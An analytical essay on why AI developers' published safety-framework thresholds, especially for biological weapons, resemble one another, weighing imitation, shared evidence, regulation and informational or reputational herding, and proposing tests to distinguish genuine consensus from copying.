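OpenAI was also the first developer to separate help with known weapons from help with new ones, in December 2023. Magic made a similar distinction in mid-2024, and Microsoft, Meta and G42 followed in February 2025. The next month, Anthropic mentioned novel weapons design in its threshold for state programmes, and by May 2026 it had a threshold specifically for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework still did not divide its biological threshold this way.

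The developers divide the problem differently. Meta has a middle category for highly skilled groups that produce or improve weapons as dangerous as known ones. OpenAI's top level concerns an expert who develops a new threat. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which covers novel weapons, now concerns a well-funded team that would otherwise need one of the few hundred world-leading specialists but doesn't have one. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace that specialist well enough for the team to design and deploy a weapon at least as destructive as COVID-19. Anthropic compares this with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

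Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, covers non-novel weapons and resembles OpenAI's High level, but Anthropic took little of its upper threshold's wording from OpenAI. Anthropic rewrote that threshold in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern", having already concluded that the old wording, read literally, covered many existing models. Its own tests therefore explain this revision better than anything a rival did.

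Microsoft's version probably derives from OpenAI's, judging by its wording. For the other companies, shared reading explains the similarity at least as well as imitation does. Sandbrink's paper on language models and biological design tools came out six months before OpenAI's framework, and a biosecurity specialist would have been familiar with the distinction between known and novel agents even without reading it. No new law or trial explains the dates.

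### Which findings led to revisions?

In February 2026, two trials reported that novices with AI answered biology questions much better but didn't complete more of the core laboratory work. These results provided a natural test of the shared-evidence explanation. If public studies were driving the thresholds, several developers might have revised their novice thresholds soon afterwards, perhaps to put more weight on practical success.

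They didn't. OpenAI repeated its novice threshold almost unchanged in May. Anthropic had reworded its own in version 3.0, on 24 February. The new wording covered only chemical and biological weapons with catastrophic potential, but still referred to people with basic technical backgrounds. Anthropic had probably drafted most of that text before the trials appeared. It cited an ambiguous laboratory trial that it had supported, but as a reason to doubt that tests could settle the matter. The trial results were mixed, so it was reasonable to leave a threshold alone, and the lack of change counts only slightly against shared evidence as the explanation for similar thresholds.

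Private findings about a company's own models seem to have mattered more. xAI dropped its draft cyber thresholds after Grok 4 exceeded them. OpenAI dropped persuasion after its models reached the medium level, one step below the level that would have blocked release. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI began its 2026 rewrite as its models approached or crossed the existing thresholds.

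Anthropic made a similar change to its threshold for automated AI research in July 2026, specifying that a model wouldn't reach the threshold if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if AI tools had made that progress much faster than it would otherwise have been. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR later calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from Anthropic's private figures, against a threshold of 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after the new definition took effect, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

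Companies may move a threshold to avoid its consequences, and xAI's revision fits that explanation fairly well. Another possible reason is that a developer learns most about a vague definition when it has to apply it to a real model. Anthropic's July revision did not keep it below the threshold for long. In November it announced that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build. OpenAI introduced monitoring that, according to Constantin, adds about 20% to its computing costs, which is an odd choice for a company that only wants an easier rule.

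Whatever their motives, several companies might revise their thresholds within a few months of one another without following a leader or relying on a common study. The leading developers' models tend to improve at about the same time, so their thresholds can become awkward at about the same time.

### New laws as a competing cause

From 2025 onwards, laws could have caused many of the changes that look like imitation. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must define measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. A developer whose model reaches the top tier, as OpenAI's Astra has on OpenAI's cyber scale, could therefore have to add another.

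California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change. Annual reviews could make revisions cluster even if companies ignore one another. The published justifications should make companies' reasons for changes easier to compare, though a company could leave out a rival's influence.

Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents for regulators, which makes the effect of California's law somewhat easier to isolate. Anthropic says it wants to keep its main policy focused on the most serious risks and will deal with additional legal requirements elsewhere. A change in its main policy is therefore less likely to be a response to the law than a change in its compliance framework is.

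A law can also spread one developer's ideas to the others. Anthropic says the principles behind voluntary frameworks, including its own, helped inform the laws in California, New York and Europe. If that is right, a rival that changes its framework to comply with one of those laws may be adopting Anthropic's ideas even if it hasn't read Anthropic's policy.

### How much can four cases show?

Developers revise so often that almost any change will have another company's revision close behind it. Suppose five rivals each revise their frameworks once a year on average, at random and independently. The chance that at least one of them publishes a revision within $t$ years of a leader's change is

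$$1 - e^{-5t}.$$

At the invented rates used here, the chance that at least one other developer revises its framework within six months is about 92%, so a researcher who compared only dates would almost always find an apparent follower. If only one revision in ten makes the same change as the leader, the chance of a match within six months falls to $1 - e^{-0.25}$, or about 22%. That is still too high for one match to be convincing.

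The four cases also aren't independent, since Anthropic removed its pledge and made its commitments about competitors in the same rewrite, with the same rationale. All four changes attracted attention, and a less prominent phrase or test might have spread more widely without anyone noticing. Members of the Frontier Model Forum could also have discussed drafts privately, so the first company to publish an idea may not have been the first to have it.

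In November 2026, Anthropic began trying out a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it won't use the model for research to make the next generation more capable. Amodei wants lawmakers to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's trial is a cleaner test of imitation than the earlier cases because no published study appears to support exactly 14 days. If another developer adopts that number before a law requires it, imitation will be the most likely reason.

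## How can genuine agreement be told from herding?

Agreement between companies is good evidence for a threshold only if each company would have set a different threshold if its own evidence had supported one. A company that herds adopts a threshold because others have, so its adoption adds little or no new information. Herding can be the most sensible choice for each company and still leave the industry with far less evidence than the same number of independent decisions would provide.

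### How twelve adoptions can rest on two studies

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, illustrates the problem with 100 diners choosing between two restaurants. Before anyone chooses, there is a 51% chance that restaurant A is better. Each diner also has a private hint, which may be wrong, and all the hints are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of them favour B, but the diner whose hint favours A happens to choose first and goes to A. The second diner infers that the first one's hint favoured A. That cancels her own hint, so she relies on the 51% and goes to A too. She would have done so whatever her hint, so the third diner learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All 100 go to A, although their combined hints make it almost certain that B is better.

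Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) independently described the same process in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. They say a cascade begins when a person's best choice no longer depends on their own information.

The same thing could happen with a biological threshold. Suppose twelve companies decide in turn whether to adopt the same one, which is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Each company studies the question privately and gets the right answer 70% of the time (an invented figure), and the companies' errors are independent. Each can see what earlier companies chose but not what their studies found. If the earlier choices and its own study leave a company exactly undecided, it follows its own study, a rule Banerjee also uses.

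The first company adopts the threshold if its study is favourable. If the second company's study is also favourable, it adopts too. If it is unfavourable, the two studies cancel out, and the second company follows its own and rejects the threshold. Two adoptions therefore reveal two favourable studies, and the odds that the threshold is sound are

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^2 \approx 5.4 \text{ to } 1,$$

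or about 84%.

An unfavourable study by the third company would reduce those odds to 2.3 to 1. The threshold would still probably be sound, so the third company adopts it whatever its own study found. The fourth company knows this, so it learns nothing from the third company's decision and adopts the threshold too. After twelve adoptions, the probability that the threshold is sound is still about 84%. If all twelve companies had published favourable studies, the odds would be $(0.7/0.3)^{12}$, or about 26,000 to 1.

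Small changes to the assumptions can make the twelve adoptions worth even less.

| What lies behind the twelve adoptions | Odds that the threshold is sound |
|---|---|
| Twelve independent favourable studies | About 26,000 to 1 |
| A cascade in which undecided companies follow their own study | 5.4 to 1 (84%) |
| A cascade in which undecided companies toss a coin | 3.1 to 1 (75%) |
| A cascade that starts with a company whose studies are right 75% of the time | 3 to 1 (75%) |

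The coin toss, which Bikhchandani and colleagues use in their main example, weakens the evidence because the second company may have adopted the threshold by chance. The last row illustrates their point about leaders. The first company is slightly better informed than the rest, so the second defers to it immediately, and everyone's choice rests on a single study. The industry can therefore end up with less evidence than if the leader knew no more than anyone else.

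A cascade is a passable way to make a decision. In the main example, where each study is right 70% of the time, the companies almost always settle on a common answer, and that answer is correct about 84% of the time. A majority vote of all twelve studies would be correct 92% of the time. An outsider who treats twelve adoptions as twelve separate findings makes a more serious mistake than the companies do.

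Perfect agreement can be a reason for suspicion when a question is difficult. If a threshold were sound and twelve independent studies were each right 70% of the time, all twelve would favour it only 1.4% of the time, so unanimity would probably mean that they had a common source. On an easier question, where each study was right 95% of the time, all twelve would favour it 54% of the time, and unanimity would be unremarkable. The real companies aren't unanimous, since four of the twelve published frameworks have no novice-style biological threshold.

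### How well the model fits AI developers

Herding requires choices too coarse to reveal the information behind them. Developers can read one another's frameworks, so they see more than a decision to adopt or reject, which could prevent herding. Banerjee describes a case in which people estimate an unknown quantity one after another, and each can name any number. Every estimate then reveals what the person knew, and later estimates converge on the truth.

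Published thresholds are fairly coarse. If a company announced how much additional risk it would accept and showed its calculation, its competitors could learn from it. They can learn much less from a threshold that refers to "significant" help to novices, because companies with quite different evidence could all have written it.

The six companies that published just before the Paris summit could hardly have copied one another in turn, but each could have given the three older frameworks more weight than its own evidence. If so, their six choices would add very little evidence beyond those three frameworks.

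Cascades are also easy to break, which helps distinguish them from other kinds of conformity. In the example with twelve companies, one unfavourable public study, as accurate as a company's own, would reduce the odds from 5.4:1 to 2.3:1. The next company with an unfavourable study of its own would then reject the threshold, however many others had adopted it. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that conformity that comes from penalties for deviating or from the benefits of matching others instead becomes harder to break with each new adopter.

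They give a possible real case from a village in New Mexico. A new hybrid corn yielded three times as much as the old variety, and the share of growers using it rose from zero to 60% between 1945 and 1947. Two years later the share had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided the corn tasted worse. Developers' agreement to focus on novices could break down in a similar way if convincing evidence showed that the main danger was helping trained biologists.

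Even occasional public evidence makes a correct cascade more likely. In a calculation by Bikhchandani and colleagues, where private information is right 75% of the time, the chance of ending in the correct cascade is 81% with no public evidence and 98% when public evidence appears on average ten times per thousand decisions. With only a few companies, one good public trial would matter far more than another framework.

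If companies keep a threshold after strong evidence against it appears, an informational cascade is a poor explanation for their agreement. They must have another reason to keep it, such as a law, the convenience of a common standard or concern for reputation.

### Herding to protect a reputation

In a cascade, people follow others because they think the others are probably right. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) instead describes managers who follow others to protect their reputations, even when they have substantial private information against the choice. This can be rational for the manager but bad for everyone else.

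The managers in this model don't know how good they are at forecasting, and employers judge them by what they chose and how it turned out. Scharfstein and Stein assume that good forecasters tend to receive similar information, so two managers who disagree make each other look incompetent. Scharfstein and Stein believed that herding depended on this assumption, but Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in their comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that it generally doesn't. Managers can herd to protect their reputations without similar information, although having it strengthens the tendency.

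Their argument applies easily to a developer's head of safety. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the industry's usual threshold is strict enough. One company adopts it, which suggests that its private evidence was favourable. The head of safety at a second company has equally reliable evidence against the threshold. The two pieces of evidence cancel out, leaving the chance at 60%. A head of safety who mainly wants to be proved right will therefore choose the usual threshold.

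The public might want the opposite. If an unnecessarily strict threshold costs society 1 unit and one that is too lax costs 2, the expected costs are

$$0.4 \times 2 = 0.8 \text{ for the usual threshold, and } 0.6 \times 1 = 0.6 \text{ for a stricter one.}$$

The stricter threshold is better for society even though it is more likely to prove unnecessary. A head of safety who is judged on being right, not on how much harm a mistake does, has no reason to choose it.

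Comparisons with competitors can make this worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention a model by Zwiebel in which managers stick to inferior industry standards because their employers judge them against other managers. Published ratings and press coverage also compare AI developers with their rivals. If a company's threshold turns out to be wrong, it can point to industry practice in its defense only if its rivals made the same mistake.

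The two kinds of herding differ in what people privately believe. A company in a cascade sincerely believes the common threshold is probably the best choice, while a company protecting its reputation may adopt that threshold even though its own specialists think it is wrong. An anonymous survey of developers' biosecurity staff could therefore detect reputational herding that comparing the published frameworks would not reveal.

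### How many opinions are twelve frameworks worth?

Statisticians have a simple way to discount opinions that depend on one another. Suppose that $n$ companies each estimate the right place for a threshold, that their errors all have variance $\sigma^2$, and that the correlation between any two companies' errors is $r$. The variance of their average estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)r\bigr).$$

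The average of $m$ fully independent estimates would have a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

$$m = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

| Correlation between errors | Twelve frameworks are worth | Eight biological thresholds are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.2 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

These correlations are assumptions, because nobody has measured $r$ for safety frameworks. Measuring it would be very difficult, since $r$ is the correlation between the companies' errors, not their answers. To tell whether two companies agree because both are right or because they share an error, researchers would need to know where the threshold should have been, and no trial has established that.

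The formula is still useful because it shows that the number of companies matters little once their opinions are substantially correlated. Their combined opinions are worth at most $1/r$ independent ones, or two at a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, a thirteenth framework from a similar company would add about 0.01 of an opinion. An outside assessment whose errors were unrelated to the companies' would add a whole opinion, so it could add more than all the frameworks published after the first combined.

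Developers' errors can be highly correlated even if none of them copied another, because they may rely on the same studies, specialists and tests. Ruling out herding is therefore not enough to show that their agreement is strong evidence.

A single value of $r$ is also a simplification. Microsoft's biological scale probably derives from OpenAI's first framework, so the two companies' errors are likely to be more closely related than those of companies that worked separately.

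### Can a follower's agreement count as evidence?

Philosophers have debated a version of this problem in which a layperson has to choose between disagreeing experts. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) gives two examples in which siding with the majority is a mistake because the extra believers don't make the claim more credible. In one, a guru's disciples believe whatever the guru believes. In the other, a listener hears a rumour from four people who all accepted it uncritically.

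Applied to thresholds, the argument has five steps:

1. A second company's agreement supports a threshold only if that company is more likely to agree when the threshold is sound than when it is unsound.
2. A company that copies the leader whatever the leader writes is equally likely to agree in both cases.
3. Its agreement therefore adds nothing to the leader's.
4. Outsiders often can't tell whether a company has copied in this way.
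5. So they shouldn't trust a threshold more just because more companies have adopted it.

Bayes' rule supports the first three steps. When a follower agrees with a leader, the odds that the threshold is sound change by a factor of

$$\frac{P(\text{follower agrees} \mid \text{leader adopted, threshold sound})}{P(\text{follower agrees} \mid \text{leader adopted, threshold unsound})}.$$

For a slavish follower, the two probabilities are equal and the factor is 1.

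A reliable expert who doesn't use their expertise on the question at hand still has a factor of 1, meaning that their agreement adds no evidence. This answers an objection Goldman considers, that experts, unlike people who spread rumours, have some reliability of their own. Excellent virologists on a company's staff, for example, don't strengthen its endorsement of a threshold if nobody asked them about it.

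Coady (2006), in *When Experts Disagree*, rejects the general principle that an opinion adds nothing unless it is independent. Coady argues that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples are unconvincing, and offers a qualified defence of giving weight to how many experts hold a view. The principle is also weak when applied to thresholds, because few companies follow another uncritically. A company may assess the leader's threshold critically before adopting it, and may have chosen carefully whom to follow.

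The value of a critical review depends on how often it catches mistakes. Suppose a threshold adopted by a leading company has a 70% chance of being sound. A second company reviews it and would approve 90% of sound thresholds and 60% of unsound ones. Its approval multiplies the odds that the threshold is sound by 1.5, raising the probability to 78%. Approval from a company that copied the leader without checking would leave the probability at 70%, while agreement from an entirely separate study that was right 70% of the time would raise it to 84%.

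Enough critical followers can together provide strong evidence. Eleven such approvals would raise the probability above 99% if each reviewer was likely to catch different mistakes. If all eleven checked for the same faults and ignored the same one, the later approvals would add very little. Coady's defence of numbers is therefore more persuasive when the followers have different expertise than when they come from the same small professional circle.

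Cascades complicate both sides of the argument, because a company's judgement counts only if its own evidence could have changed its decision. The second company in the earlier example saw the leader's choice, but it would have rejected the threshold if its own study had been unfavourable, so its adoption counts as a full opinion. The third company is just as competent and careful, but its adoption counts for nothing because it would have adopted the threshold whatever its own study found. Coady also uses cascades to explain what is right in the principle he otherwise rejects.

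In *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt survey the later debate and ask whether a layperson should look for independence or for "qualified numbers". Qualified numbers seem the better choice for safety frameworks, because full independence is unrealistic in such a small field. An outsider can still give more weight to companies that show signs of having checked what they adopted.

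### Four tests for a shared threshold

Researchers can agree for reasons that have nothing to do with knowledge, such as a common foe or a common bias. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, Miller (2013) identifies three conditions under which a consensus is likely to reflect knowledge: the members mean the same thing and use the same standards of evidence (social calibration), different kinds of evidence appear to point the same way (apparent consilience of evidence), and the group is socially diverse.

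The first requirement is that companies share meanings and standards, because otherwise there may be no agreement to explain. If two companies mean different amounts by "significant" uplift, it makes little sense to ask whether they agreed independently.

Diversity among those who agree matters because a group can share an interest as well as evidence. All the developers pay for safeguards and lose sales if they delay a model, so their agreement on a lenient threshold is weaker evidence that the threshold is sound than their agreement on an expensive one. If public-health agencies, insurers and biosecurity specialists with no AI funding also supported the threshold, shared commercial interest would no longer explain the consensus.

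Together with the arguments about followers, these conditions suggest four tests that an outsider could apply to a threshold.

The case for a threshold should rest on several independent kinds of evidence, such as laboratory trials, records of past attacks and police knowledge of what would-be attackers have tried. Citations can exaggerate how many there are, so a reader has to trace them back and count five papers that rely on one analysis as one line of evidence on that point. A quick check is to remove the most important source and see whether the rest still supports the threshold. A company can meet this standard without running its own trials, as long as it has looked at evidence that could have led it to a different threshold.

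A company's public reasons for a threshold are evidence of genuine agreement only if they favour that threshold over a nearby alternative. The potential for biological weapons to kill a great many people supports having a threshold, but it doesn't explain why a company chose novices over trained technicians, or 2021 as a baseline year over 2023. Outsiders who can't judge the biology can still learn something from such reasons. Goldman points out that a layperson can see whether one expert regularly answers a rival's objections while the rival has no reply, although a polished speaker may seem better informed than they are.

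Publishing reasons also helps to prevent a cascade, because later companies can learn from the evidence itself. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare people who see only earlier choices with people who see the information behind them. In the first group, a cascade can continue indefinitely in the wrong direction unless new public information arrives, but in the second, enough contrary information eventually changes everyone's behaviour. Some biological evidence is too dangerous to publish, but a company could show it to vetted reviewers and publish their conclusions.

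If agreement is genuine, a company or industry body should be able to name the best alternative it rejected and explain why. One obvious alternative is a threshold that puts more emphasis on help to experts. Dissenters need not have won, as long as their argument could have changed the result. A lack of recorded dissent could mean that everyone agreed or that nobody asked the people who didn't. Miller's *Consensus, Controversy, and Coproduction* (2024) treats the handling of dissent as part of the same problem as recognising real consensus.

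**Willingness to diverge.** If a company has departed from the leaders when its evidence differed, its agreement with them elsewhere is more likely to be genuine. Cohere, for example, left out several of the usual risks and gave a reason. But divergence can be convenient, as when a developer relaxes a threshold that its own model has just crossed. A company that adopts a stricter rule than its competitors, despite the disadvantage, provides much better evidence that it judges independently.

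A company could pass all four tests on paper by writing its reasons after choosing its threshold. Dated drafts would help guard against this. It would also help if the company stated, before a study's results were known, which results would lead it to change the threshold. Even a company that passes honestly could have the wrong threshold, because the available evidence might be misleading.

### Why a copied threshold may be worth having

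Copying often improves a company's own decision. In the example with twelve companies, a third company would be right 70% of the time if it relied only on its own study and 84% of the time if it followed the first two adopters. A small developer that can't afford a team of virologists may do better with a competitor's threshold than with one it invented. But later companies lose the chance to learn from the copier's own study, a loss Banerjee calls a herd externality.

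Some parts of a threshold, such as the baseline year, the definition of a novice and the format for reporting test results, are also more useful when all developers use the same ones. Choosing them is partly like choosing a side of the road to drive on, where it hardly matters which side drivers use as long as they all use the same one.

A copied limit on how much help a model may safely give needs independent support in a way that a copied definition doesn't, because companies can't make a dangerous amount of help safe by agreeing on it.

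Whether a common level makes the public safer depends partly on how attackers choose their tools. Suppose that eight companies each have a 10% chance of setting a threshold too leniently. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.9^8 \approx 57\%,$$

while the chance that all eight do is one in 100 million. If they all copy the same threshold, both chances are 10%. An attacker who can use any of the eight models needs only one lenient company, so in this respect the common threshold is much safer.

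This argument depends on attackers having no better option than those eight companies, but several capable developers have published no threshold. It also leaves out how people discover mistakes. When thresholds vary, a stricter company may add safeguards early and find evidence of misuse that warns the others. If every company uses the same threshold and it is too lenient, they may all miss the danger and take the lack of warnings as a sign of safety.

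A useful standard can be harder to correct than a cascade. One public study may be enough to break a cascade, but a company that abandons a common standard gives up the benefits of matching its competitors. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite the Beta video system as a better technology that was driven out partly because of such benefits. A biological threshold could become similarly entrenched once developers build tests around it and regulators write it into guidance.

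The economists' models suggest how developers could keep the benefits of a common standard with less risk of a common mistake. Banerjee found that a large group can do better if the first few people must choose without seeing anyone else's choice. Developers could submit sealed drafts of a new threshold, with their reasons, to a government institute before reading one another's. The institute would publish the drafts together, and the companies could then agree on a common text. Hearing from the least-informed companies first would also help, since Bikhchandani and colleagues show that when a well-informed leader speaks early, everyone else may follow without revealing their own evidence. Companies that copy the result should name their source, so that readers don't count one judgement several times.
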